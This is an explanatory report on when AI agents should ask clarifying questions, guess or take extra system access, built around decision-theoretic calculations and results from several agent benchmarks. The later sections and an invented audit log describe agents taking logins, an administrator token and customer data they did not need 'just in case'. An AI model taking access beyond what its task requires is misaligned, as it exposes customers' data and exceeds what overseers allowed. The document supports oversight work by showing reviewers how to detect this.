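In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research derived thresholds of this kind for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. After training on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant, LookOut estimated the probability that a message called for using the calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead.

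If the program can only act or do nothing, it should act when p × G > (1 − p) × L, where p is the probability that the action is wanted, G is how much better a wanted action is than doing nothing, and L is how much worse an unwanted action is than doing nothing. This means p must be above L / (L + G). For example, if an unwanted action does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, p must be above 75%.

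A question is usually better than an unwanted action, but it is worse than doing the right thing without asking. A program that can ask therefore has two thresholds for p. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the higher one.

The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action does more harm, so the program should be surer before acting. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold falls. A fixed rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 80%" ignores these differences. Suppose the manager will present the figures to the board, so that wrong figures are worth −1 instead of 0, and the agent delivers nothing if it asks and gets no usable answer. The probability needed to justify a guess rises from 0.90 to 0.95. At the original probability of 0.4, guessing is worth −0.21,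 which is worse than delivering nothing.

LookOut also waited longer to offer help when a message was longer, because Horvitz had found that people reading longer messages wanted more time before an offer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their tasks. The manager's agent can avoid both needless access and rework by asking its question before the first login. While it waits, it can save time by preparing the parts of the report that don't depend on the answer.

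An agent can also give a partial answer. When LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and let the user do the rest. Horvitz recommends that a program do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. The manager's agent could draft the report and leave the table empty, which would give the manager something useful without committing to a system.

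Guessing is less attractive if the task will recur. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that billing is the right choice and would use it anyway if it got no usable answer. Asking raises its chance of success by 0.0475, just under the 0.05 penalty for interrupting the manager, so asking isn't worthwhile for one report. If the same answer also settles next quarter's report, it is worth nearly twice as much and the agent should ask. This holds only if the agent keeps the answer and the manager's needs don't change.

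### Searching first, and correcting afterwards

Before asking or acting, the agent can read what it already has access to, which adds no exposure. Suppose reading the manager's folder lowers the value of the outcome by 0.01 and settles the choice of system half the time. If the folder settles it, the agent takes one login and gets 0.99. If not, the agent asks and gets 0.89. After subtracting 0.01 for the reading, the average is 0.93, compared with 0.89 for asking immediately. With these numbers, searching first is better as long as the folder has more than a 10% chance of holding the answer.

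But this assumes that whatever the agent finds in the folder is correct, and old reports can point to the wrong system. In this example, searching first does as well as asking only if the answer found there is right at least 92% of the time.

Even an inconclusive search can help the agent ask a better question. "Which system should I use?" requires the manager to know all the options. After searching, the agent could instead ask, "Your last three reports used billing, but this one is for the sales team. Should I use billing or sales data?" The manager can answer in one word and see why the choice matters. This question will probably take less of the manager's time and is more likely to get a usable answer, though a busy manager may accept whichever option the agent mentions first.

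The user can also correct the agent after it acts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that most earlier work on clarifying questions ended the interaction as soon as the agent gave its answer. In their method, a language model keeps a weighted list of what the user might want. It simulates how the user would reply to a question and how the user would correct a finished result, then compares the two. They found that when corrections took little effort, asking a question was often no better than acting first.

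This supports stating an assumption in some cases. Suppose the agent uses billing data and says so at the top of the report, and the manager always notices if this is wrong. In the 60% of cases where it is wrong, the agent needs a second login, which adds 0.01 in effort and 0.10 in exposure, and the manager spends effort r on the correction. The expected value is 0.99 − 0.6 × (0.11 + r), which is higher than that of asking if r is below about 0.057. Stating the assumption is therefore better until a correction takes about as much effort as a question.

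The result depends heavily on the manager noticing wrong choices. If the manager misses one in ten, stating the assumption is worth at most 0.87 even when corrections take no time or effort, so asking is better. Some actions also can't be undone. The manager can ask for a new table, but can't recall an email that customers have read or be sure of removing every copy of their data. The agent should ask before steps like these, even if it would draft a table on an assumption.

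These comparisons suggest when each response is best.

| Response | Best when |
|---|---|
| Search with existing access | The answer is probably there, is likely to be current and is cheap to find |
| Ask | The readings lead to different results, the user probably knows the answer, and no cheaper source does |
| Guess and state the assumption | One reading is very likely, or the user will reliably notice a mistake and can reverse it cheaply |
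| Guess without saying so | Any reasonable reading gives an equally good result |
| Take access one system at a time | The systems can reveal the answer, asking is expensive or impossible, and later requests are fairly quick |
| Take broad access at once | The systems can reveal the answer, asking is expensive or impossible, and either exposure is very low or later requests are very slow |

### When the probabilities are unknown

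An agent rarely has a reliable probability for each reading of the task, and calculating with invented numbers can make them look precise. But a rough estimate is often enough. In the manager's case, the agent only needs to know whether its best guess is more than about 90% likely to be right, so an estimate of 40% could be wrong by 30 percentage points without changing the decision. Horvitz also let users set LookOut's two thresholds directly, so they didn't have to assign a number to every outcome.

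Errors matter more when a question's benefits and drawbacks are nearly equal. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which identifying one of 100 animals was worth 1 point and diagnosing one of 15 diseases was worth 10. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated the probabilities and asked a question whenever its estimated value exceeded the penalty for asking. With penalties of 0.01 to 0.05 points per question, this did better than the best of several simpler strategies tuned for each penalty. At 0.10, it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for the best alternative. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, compared with 0 for never asking.

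If the probabilities are correct, the rule shouldn't do worse on average than acting immediately, because the model asks only when the expected gain is positive. The loss at 0.20 therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help, though chance may have contributed. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases. An agent should probably ask a burdensome question only when the expected benefit clearly exceeds the burden, and it should be equally wary of a confident guess when a mistake would be serious.

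A more basic problem is that the agent's list may not include the right reading. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the manager wants figures from a finance spreadsheet the agent doesn't know about. The guess falls from 0.39 to 0.35, and taking all four logins falls from 0.51 to 0.425. Asking stays at 0.89 if the question is open enough for the manager to name the spreadsheet, but a multiple-choice question might not reveal it. Dong and colleagues restricted their agents to closed questions to keep the calculation manageable, but real agents should allow the answer "none of these".

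### When the user doesn't know the answer

The manager may be unsure which system is right, or may give the wrong answer. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies how agents remember users' preferences, analyses a simple version of this problem in which the agent must accept or reject something and each reply has a fixed chance of being wrong. Always asking is better than making the best unaided decision if the replies' error rate plus the penalty for asking is lower than that decision's error rate. This result shows how accurate replies need to be, but the paper explicitly doesn't treat it as evidence that real replies are that accurate.

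In the manager's case, asking is better than opening systems one login at a time if more than 74% of replies are usable, assuming the task fails whenever a reply isn't. But if the manager says "I don't know", the agent can still start opening systems one at a time, and the only loss is the effort spent on the question. Asking first is then worthwhile even if only 17% of replies are usable. A confident wrong answer is more dangerous because it doesn't prompt the agent to try anything else. The agent can reduce this risk by checking the reply against what it has already read, such as the total in an old report.

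### When costs are hard to price

There is no standard measure of how much an interruption burdens the user, either. Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty, which they describe as a simplification. A fifth question in an hour probably annoys people more than the first, so an agent that expects several gaps in its instructions should save its interruptions for the most valuable questions. Answers can also expose medical details or other private information, so an agent should ask for no more than it needs, just as it should with logins.

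Some published penalties for asking questions measure something other than the burden on the user. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, study robots that look for a particular object and can ask for help. They couldn't calculate exactly how much each answer would reduce the robot's uncertainty, so they estimated the usefulness of four kinds of question from collections of human navigation instructions. The penalty is 0.240 for asking for directions and 0.103 for asking whether a visible object is the right one. A successful search with one request for directions scores about 0.79 instead of 1. The penalty for directions is higher because they give the robot more help. That suits a test of how well the robot can navigate alone, but when someone is deciding whether an agent should interrupt a manager, a more helpful answer is a reason to ask.

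Exposure is the hardest factor to estimate, since it combines a small chance of a leak with a large and uncertain loss. An expected loss of 0.10 could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that does 100 times as much damage as the report is worth. Few companies could defend either number, but they can still work out how large the expected loss would have to be to change the decision. In the manager's case, asking is worth 0.89 and taking all four logins is worth 0.81 even if the expected loss is zero, so nobody needs to estimate it to choose between them.

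If the manager can't be reached, the agent has to choose between taking logins one at a time and taking all four, and the better choice depends on the expected harm from each extra login. The dividing line was 0.015 times the report's value per extra login. If a leak would do 100 times as much damage as the report is worth, that equals a leak chance of about 1 in 6,700 per extra login. A security team may not know the exact chance, but it may be able to judge whether a read-only login or an administrator's token is above or below that line.

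A question interrupts the manager, but much of the harm from a leak would fall on the customers whose data is in the four databases. An agent that considers only the manager's convenience will therefore underestimate the harm from exposure, even if it does the rest of the calculation carefully.

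## When agents ask, what they ask and what the answers are worth

The comparison of questions, guesses and logins assumed that an agent asks the right question whenever asking is its best option. In experiments where a simulated user is ready to answer, agents often don't ask. When they do, asking reverses much of the drop in success caused by incomplete instructions, but seldom all of it.

### What an answer adds

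Pu and colleagues measured this across three existing tests. MCP-Atlas has fairly short tasks that use many connected tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro has agents repair faults in real code. They deleted one or two details from each instruction to make 285 incomplete versions. Each agent attempted every version three times without the ask tool and three times with it. The table shows the percentage of versions each agent solved in at least one of three runs, without and then with the tool.

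| Agent | MCP-Atlas: ask rate | Solved | TheAgentCompany: ask rate | Solved | SWE-Bench Pro: ask rate | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47 → 78 | 48% | 32 → 39 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39 → 71 | 79% | 29 → 35 | 11% | 79 → 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42 → 74 | 87% | 34 → 40 | 81% | 69 → 91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46 → 72 | 18% | 32 → 37 | 12% | 69 → 73 |
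| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44 → 65 | 32% | 32 → 36 | 0% | 73 → 72 |

Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the MCP-Atlas tasks when it had complete instructions and 78% when it had to ask for what was missing. The 100% is slightly inflated because the researchers had picked tasks that this model and two others could solve.

Most of the gain on MCP-Atlas came from gaps that agents couldn't fill by themselves. On the 50 versions where every trial run had failed, the ask tool raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 14% to 70%. On the 20 versions where trial runs had reliably inferred the missing detail, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 90% to 100% and GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85%, a difference of two tasks each. Most agents also gained more when two details were missing than when one was. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 42 percentage points with two missing and 13 with one. This fits the earlier point that facts can be worth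 more together than separately, although the one-detail and two-detail sets contain different tasks.

GPT-5.2 asked most often on all three tests. On MCP-Atlas it gained the least per question, at 0.07 percentage points for each question it asked across all its runs, while the other agents gained 0.15 to 0.17. But a low average gain doesn't prove that an agent asks too much. An agent that asks only when the need is obvious will have a high average and may still skip questions worth asking. Asking often helped GPT-5.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, where it was the only agent whose success rose by more than a few points.

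Small gains in these results are unreliable. When Gemini 3 Flash had the ask tool on SWE-Bench Pro, its average checkpoint score rose by 7.0 points, even though it never used the tool. The gains of 4 to 7 points on TheAgentCompany could also be due to chance.

The ask rates also come from agents whose prompt warned them that the task might be missing critical information. It told them to use the ask tool for any missing details and said that an automatic grader would look for exact answers.

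### Telling the agent that the user is busy

Pu and colleagues then changed what the prompt said about the user to see whether agents ask less when interrupting the user seems like a bigger burden. They tested this only with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas, where the model's average checkpoint score without the ask tool was 39.3%.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checkpoint score |
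|---|---|---|
| A very busy executive, not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting in a live session, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The returns from extra questions seem to fall steeply. Saying nothing about the user led to 62 more questions and 6.6 more points than describing a busy executive, or about 0.11 points per extra question. Describing a waiting user led to another 80 questions but added only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 per question, and that gain may be noise. A company that tells its agent never to disturb anyone will probably lose useful questions, but telling it to ask freely may mostly add interruptions.

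The agent was also selective about which questions it dropped. It asked 0.99 questions per run when the detail was essential and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when it could infer the detail and the user was busy.

These prompts described the user's time and also gave the agent instructions. The one about the waiting user included "Do not guess", and the one about the executive included an instruction to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. So the experiment partly measures how well the model follows instructions. It also doesn't show what a question penalty would do in training, because the agent lost no points for asking. The researchers recorded questions and scores but not the access that agents acquired, so these runs don't show whether the agent that asked less took more access instead.

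(The count of 186 questions doesn't quite fit the 73% ask rate in the first table, which would imply about 243, so the published ask rates are best read as approximate.)

### Asking without much encouragement

Agents seem to ask less when nothing prompts them to look for a gap. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* includes 300 unscripted sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany, with an ask tool available throughout. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On the same test, with the warning in the prompt, Pu and colleagues recorded 87%, 79% and 32%, respectively. The two studies used different tasks, so the warning may not explain the whole difference.

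In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly the prompt encouraged an agent to ask questions. They had a language model shorten the detailed reports of 500 software faults in SWE-Bench Verified, removing important information. The agent received either the full report or the short one. An ideal agent would ask about every short report and no full ones. The table compares the mildest of three prompts, which told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, with the strongest, which said that asking was critical to success.

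| Model | Asked about short reports: mild → strong prompt | Asked about full reports: mild → strong prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% → 82% | 8% → 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% → 90% | 0% → 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% → 34% | 0% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% → 6% | 30% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% → 94% | 46% → 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Under the strong prompt, all three Claude models asked about more of the short reports and got better at telling short reports from full ones, but only Claude Sonnet 4 did so without also asking about more of the full ones. Llama 3.1 asked about both kinds at nearly the same rate under either prompt, so its questions were almost useless as a sign that something was missing. The strong prompt was meant to make models ask more, but DeepSeek-V2 asked less, and the researchers don't explain why. Someone who adds "ask if unsure" to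 a prompt therefore can't predict the effect without testing that particular model on both complete and incomplete instructions.

Two features of the experiment could have skewed its results in opposite directions. The short reports lacked the code snippets and error messages that real but incomplete reports usually contain, which should have made the gaps easier to spot. The researchers also counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked after that would have counted as not asking.

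The models in that table date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones still miss most of the questions they should ask. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 419 incomplete programming requirements, each with a list of the questions an agent should ask, and 80 complete ones. Each agent could ask up to five questions before writing the program. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the listed questions, and 59% of the questions it asked were on the list. The corresponding figures were 32% and 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 16% and 42% for Grok 4.5. The models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might do better at a higher one.

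How much an agent appears to ask depends heavily on the test. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a web article for users of OpenAI's coding agent, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 covered 75% of the necessary questions in ClarEval, which adds ambiguity to short programming problems. In Ning and colleagues' phone tasks, Claude Opus 5 asked for 44% of the facts that only the user knew. Studies also differ in what they count as asking. When an agent takes no action, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) counts a clarifying question separately from a refusal, a deferral or an empty reply. A study that counted all four as asking would report a higher ask rate.

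All these rates come from tests in which another language model or a fixed list of answers stands in for the user. Deployed agents could ask more or less often, because their prompts differ from those in the tests and real people take longer to reply.

Search agents face the same choice more directly, because they can always run another search instead of asking. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao et al., 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a test in which an ambiguity arises partway through a long search. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports that agents that kept searching often did worse than agents that guessed. This fits the earlier point that looking further can't reveal a preference nobody has written down.

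### Giving the decision to a second agent

An agent working on a task may be badly placed to notice that the task is unclear. Liu and colleagues' experiments suggested this, since models in the middle of a job often took the obvious next step even after the task description had disappeared. To address the problem, Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, had one agent edit code based on shortened reports from SWE-Bench Verified while a second agent watched the run and decided whether information was missing.

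With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, while a single agent that did both jobs solved 61.2%. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* reports that, in the same study, an agent that couldn't ask solved 54.8% and an agent with the full reports solved 70.4%. The missing details therefore lowered the solve rate by 15.6 percentage points, of which the single agent recovered 6.4 and the pair 14.6.

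The pair also seems to have chosen well when to ask. It asked questions on 69% of the tasks, three per task. It solved 76.9% of the tasks it didn't ask about, almost the same as the 77.6% for the agent that couldn't ask. If both figures refer to the same tasks, as they appear to, the pair mostly didn't ask where an answer wouldn't have helped. A pair built on another model, Kimi K2.6, reached the same success rate but asked questions on 87% of the tasks, nearly nine per task.

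Part of the benefit may have come from asking sooner. The single Claude agent asked 44% of its questions late in the run, while the pair asked 42% early and 43% in the middle.

Fang and colleagues tested the same design with four other models on their programming requirements, and it helped much less. On average, agents asked 24% of the needed questions, up from 19%, but precision fell from 42% to 33%. For GPT-5.5, precision fell from 59% to 34%. One possible reason is that these requirements lead to short programs, which give the second agent little to watch. In a long repair job, it can see the first agent get stuck or make an assumption. The two studies also used different measures, with Edwards and Schuster reporting solved tasks and Fang and colleagues reporting questions that match a list.

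Fang and colleagues' own method checks the questions instead of the agent's confidence. It works in four steps.

1. The model proposes many candidate questions, each with two plausible answers.
2. It discards questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour, or that the requirement already answers. To reject a question as already answered, it must cite the text that answers it.
3. For each remaining question it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups give different outputs on at least one input, with at least two of the three programs in each group agreeing.
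4. It asks one of the surviving questions, uses the reply to decide which others are still needed, and stops when none are.

Across the four models, this method raised the share of needed questions asked to 38% and precision to 45%, both higher than with the ordinary prompt. It missed some of the needed questions because the third step discards a question whenever the programs happen not to reveal a difference. For GPT-5-mini, skipping that step raised the share of needed questions asked from 35% to 39% but lowered precision from 36% to 28%.

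The third step automates a check from the earlier procedure for finding gaps: ignoring any difference between readings that changes nothing. A programmer's agent can easily run this check because six throwaway programs do no harm. The manager's agent can't do the same directly, because it would have to log in to both the billing and sales systems to compare their figures, and asking is meant to avoid that access. It could still reason about what each system records, or compare figures in the old reports.

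### What agents ask

The quality of an agent's questions appears to limit what it gets back. Pu and colleagues had a language model review the runs that contained questions and mark faults in the questioning. The most common fault was bundling several questions into one. In 41% of these runs, averaged over the five models, the agent asked about the wrong thing, and in 26% it asked too little. Among runs where the agent asked and still failed, the figures were 58% and 48%. Poor questions may have caused some of those failures, but a hard task could also lead to both a poor question and a failure.

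One fault on the list, bundling questions, is debatable. The reviewer marked it down because a user may answer only some of the questions, but bundling also reduces interruptions, and the agent can check that the user answered each one.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied question quality by requiring agents to ask questions. When a simulated user answered them, agents solved up to 74% more of the tasks with short reports than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many tasks this way as it did with full reports, while Llama 3.1 solved 54% as many.

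The number of questions explained little of this. Qwen 3 Coder asked six per task and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, yet the answers gave both models about the same amount of new information, according to a rough measure that compares numerical representations of what the agent knew before and after. The researchers attribute the difference to whether the models read the code before asking. The Claude Sonnet models read it first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there, such as how the program was supposed to behave. Qwen 3 Coder and DeepSeek-V2 asked straight away, and some of their questions were about details already in the code.

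DeepSeek-V2 also asked about implementation details that a person reporting a fault may well not know. This is like asking the manager, "Which table in the billing database holds cancellations?" The manager knows what the figures are for but has probably never seen the database. A better question is whether the report should count cancelled subscriptions or contracts that customers declined to renew. The manager can answer that, and the agent can find the right table itself.

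Relevance and answerability are therefore separate requirements. A question about the database table is relevant but unanswerable, while one about the manager's favourite chart colour is answerable but hardly relevant. Fang and colleagues describe recent work in which Vijayvargiya's group trains models to choose questions by these two properties. *Asking What Matters* (2026) likewise aims to generate better questions for software tasks, so that agents burden users less.

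How much an answer helps also depends on how well the agent uses it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 drew almost the same amount of information from the simulated user, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of tasks and Haiku 26.8%. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes learned from the user which files to change and then searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52% of tasks when it had been told the files and 55% when it hadn't. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% when it had been told the files and 38% when it hadn't, though the tasks in which it asked for the files may have differed from the rest.

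Comparisons between models are weak evidence about what makes a good question, because the models differ in many other ways. In the 300 unscripted sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% and GPT-5.2 in 3%, even though Claude asked far less. The researchers suggest that better questions might explain this, though when they read the questions, they found GPT-5.2's more specific ("Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?") and Claude's broader. General skill at the tasks is at least as likely an explanation.

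### Choosing a question by expected information gain

An agent with several possible questions needs some way to rank them. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use expected information gain, which is how much the reply should reduce the agent's uncertainty about the result the user wants. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p(h) × log₂ p(h)

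Here h is a possible result and p(h) is the probability that it is the right one. If n results are equally likely, this comes to log₂ n, and the unit is the bit. The expected gain from a question q is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the reply:

EIG(q) = H(now) − Σ p(y) × H(given y)

If both meanings of "quarter" cover the same dates, the manager's request could refer to any of eight reports, because there are four systems and the losses in each can be counted in customers or in revenue. If all eight are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

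The probability of a yes to "Do you want billing data?" is 2/8. A yes leaves two possible reports, or 1 bit of uncertainty, and a no leaves six, or 2.58 bits. The expected gain is 3 − (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2.58), or about 0.81 bits. The table shows the same calculation for other questions.

| Question | How the replies divide the eight reports | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar or financial quarter? | All eight remain | 0 bits |
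| Do you want billing data? | 2 and 6 | 0.81 bits |
| Customers or revenue? | 4 and 4 | 1 bit |
| Which of the four systems? | 2, 2, 2 and 2 | 2 bits |
| Which of these eight reports? | 1 each | 3 bits |

The best yes-or-no question divides the possibilities in half. A question with more possible replies can narrow the possibilities further, but the last question makes the manager read eight descriptions. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore penalise questions that take more effort to answer, and favour those with few possible replies that still divide the possibilities evenly.

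An agent isn't given a list of possibilities like the eight reports, so in their method the model first generates a sample of solutions that fit the instruction. It then proposes questions and scores each by how the replies would divide the sample. It asks the highest-scoring question, adds the reply to the instruction and repeats. The method treats all the solutions that fit the instruction as equally likely, because the model's own probabilities would tend to reflect what most people want, and a question is most useful when this user wants something else. In a guessing game and in programming tasks, the researchers found that this clarified the task better than asking the model directly for a good question.

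Howard's objection to measuring information by probabilities alone also applies here, because entropy doesn't account for how serious each mistake would be. "Customers or revenue?" scores higher than "Do you want billing data?", even if the agent could put both measures in the table and using the wrong system would spoil the whole report. Expected information gain is therefore more useful when the agent can't estimate the value of the results, or when its mistakes would be about equally serious.

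The sample of solutions can also mislead, because solutions may differ when the model makes errors as well as when the instruction is unclear. Kobalczyk and colleagues stress that a model can be very uncertain about a clear task. Fang and colleagues tested an older method that writes several programs from one requirement and asks questions when the programs behave differently. Averaged over four models, only 17% of its questions were needed. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues try to separate the two sources of uncertainty by listing the values each tool setting could take. This is easier when the agent is filling in a booking form than when it is writing a report. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* applies the idea to training by rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty.

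### How quickly an answer loses its value

Even the right question can come too late. To measure this, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* disabled the agent's ask tool and inserted the missing detail as a user message at a fixed point in the run. It set this point as a percentage of the actions the same model normally needed with the complete instruction. The study covers 84 of Pu and colleagues' incomplete versions and more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the percentage solved in at least one of three runs.

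| Test and missing detail | Complete instruction | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

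On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal near the start of a run helped nearly as much as having it from the outset, but by the 70% point learning it no longer helped. The researchers attribute this to how much of the earlier work depends on the missing detail. Nearly every action depends on the goal, while the choice of data or tool affects only some steps, and an agent can sometimes discover the right choice while exploring. MCP-Atlas runs have only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes at the first or second action, before the agent has built much on a wrong assumption.

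The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. The results don't support this in general. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents did better with an answer at the 90% point than with none, for all three kinds of gap in the table. The strongest evidence for the claim is from tasks with missing inputs on MCP-Atlas, where success fell from 33% with no answer to 25% with a very late one, but that is a difference of only about two of the 28 task-model pairs. On TheAgentCompany, agents solved so few tasks even with complete instructions that timing made no visible difference.

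The SWE-Bench Pro figures are also weaker evidence about timing than they appear. Some of the tasks normally took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment on those tasks. Some scores are also higher than with the complete instruction, so chance must account for part of the pattern.

Late answers also waste work. On TheAgentCompany, up to 22% of an agent's earlier work was wasted when the answer came 90% of the way through a run, and none was wasted when it came at 10%. The researchers counted an action as wasted if it didn't occur in runs with the complete instruction. This overstates the loss, because an agent can learn something from such an action.

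In the unscripted sessions, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked at 50%. The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time, especially about goals. That conclusion combines two tests, with the sessions coming from TheAgentCompany and the steep decline for goals from MCP-Atlas. It is still sensible for an agent to settle the goal first. Questions about inputs can wait a little while the agent looks for the answer in what it already has.

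The study measures only whether the agent finished the task correctly. An answer can come too late to prevent unnecessary exposure but still help the agent finish the task. If the manager's agent has already exported customer names from billing when it learns that the manager wanted sales data, it can still correct the report, but it can't undo the export. Similarly, a question that would have made a login unnecessary can no longer prevent that access once the agent has logged in.

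## Telling needed access from access taken just in case

Someone overseeing an agent needs to check what access it took as well as what it delivered. The log of a run usually lists the logins, tokens and files the agent obtained, but the reason for each is harder to find. An unused login may have been taken just in case, or it may be a wasted step or an ordinary part of a search.

### Reading an agent's log

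A reviewer can check the three conditions for hedging acquisition (excess, uncertainty about the task, and timing) in four steps.

1. List the access the agent obtained during the run. This includes logins, tokens, raised permissions and copied data, but not the access it started with.
2. Mark what the task used. An item counts as used if the result, or a decision on the way to it, depended on that item.
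3. Note when the need became known. This is the first moment at which the instruction, the context or something the agent found called for the access. Compare it with the time the agent took it.
4. Look for a reason. Just before the request there may be an open question about the task, an error message, a planned step or nothing relevant.

The table applies the steps to an invented log for the manager's request.

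| Time | Access obtained | Used? | When the need became known | What came just before | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | Billing login | Yes, for the final table | 9:04 | An old report that named billing as its source | Needed |
| 9:05 | Sales login | No | Never | A note: "in case they mean contracts" | Hedging acquisition |
| 9:11 | Administrator token for billing | Yes, for the export | Never, because the ordinary login still worked | A time-out | Reaction to an obstacle |
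| 9:14 | Copy of the customer names | No | 9:12 | A plan to match account numbers | Wasted, but not a hedge |
| 9:20 | Support login | No | Never | Nothing relevant | Unclear |

For the administrator token, the reviewer also has to know whether a weaker option was still available. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* defines a choice as over-privileged if the agent hasn't yet ruled out a less powerful tool that could do the job. Here the agent could have tried the ordinary login again.

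The list in step 1 is only as complete as the logging. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu and colleagues intercepted shell commands such as `git` and `curl`, but coding agents' built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files don't go through the shell. So they also recorded each agent's event stream and compared the files before and after the run. Because they kept all these records, they could apply a new rule to old runs without repeating them.

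A reviewer should also write down everything each token permits, including what the agent didn't use. A token that the agent requested to read one table may also allow it to delete the table, and the exposure depends on everything the token allows.

Step 4 is the weakest because many logs contain no reason, and a reason the model wrote down may not be what produced the action. A note such as "in case they mean contracts" is good evidence when it appears before the request. An explanation the agent gives only when asked later is much weaker evidence.

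### Why unused access proves little

Access often goes unused for reasons other than hedging, so counting all unused access as hedging would be simpler but inaccurate. The agent may have had a definite plan that changed, as with the customer names. The company's sign-in system may grant billing and sales access together, so an agent that asks for one gets both. Or the agent may have opened a wrong system first while searching for the right one.

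The count also misses hedges that later turn out to be useful.

A rise in unused access when instructions are vague is more informative, but agents also do more work of every kind when they are unsure, as the token counts in *AM-Bench* suggested. When they read and retry more, they have more chances to pick up access they don't use.

### The same task with and without the missing fact

Running the same task in two versions gives much better evidence than reading one log. One version of the manager's request names billing as the source and the other doesn't. The model, harness, four systems and available logins stay the same. The tester then counts the runs in which the agent took a login it didn't need.

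Suppose this happens in 10% of runs when the request names billing and in 30% when it doesn't. The missing fact then accounts for about 20 percentage points, and the other 10 reflect a habit the agent has even when the task is clear. About 60 runs of each version would give a roughly 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

Some of those 20 points may still come from searching, so the order of events matters. An agent that is searching opens one system and looks at it before deciding whether to request another, while one that is hedging requests several before looking in any. The two are easier to tell apart if only the manager knows the missing fact, because the agent then can't find it by searching the systems.

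A third version can rule out failure as the reason the agent takes extra access. The request names billing, but the first login attempt fails. The agent knows what the manager wants, so any extra access it takes is a response to the failure.

The published studies described below resemble parts of this design. They vary the target, what the agent is told it may touch, or the obstacles in its way. None compares the access agents take when a fact about the task is missing with the access they take when it is provided, so the studies are evidence about related behaviour.

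### What agents do when the target is vague

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* has the most useful design. Its test, UnderSpecBench, covers DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Its 69 task families include deleting old branches of a code repository and rolling back a release. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool.

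Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, which makes 2,208 prompts in total. The versions vary in how clearly they state the action the user wants (four levels), how clearly they identify the object to act on (four levels, from a full and unique name down to phrases like "the old one"), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or production system. The files, the tools and the correct action are the same in all 32, so the researchers can attribute differences in behaviour to the wording.

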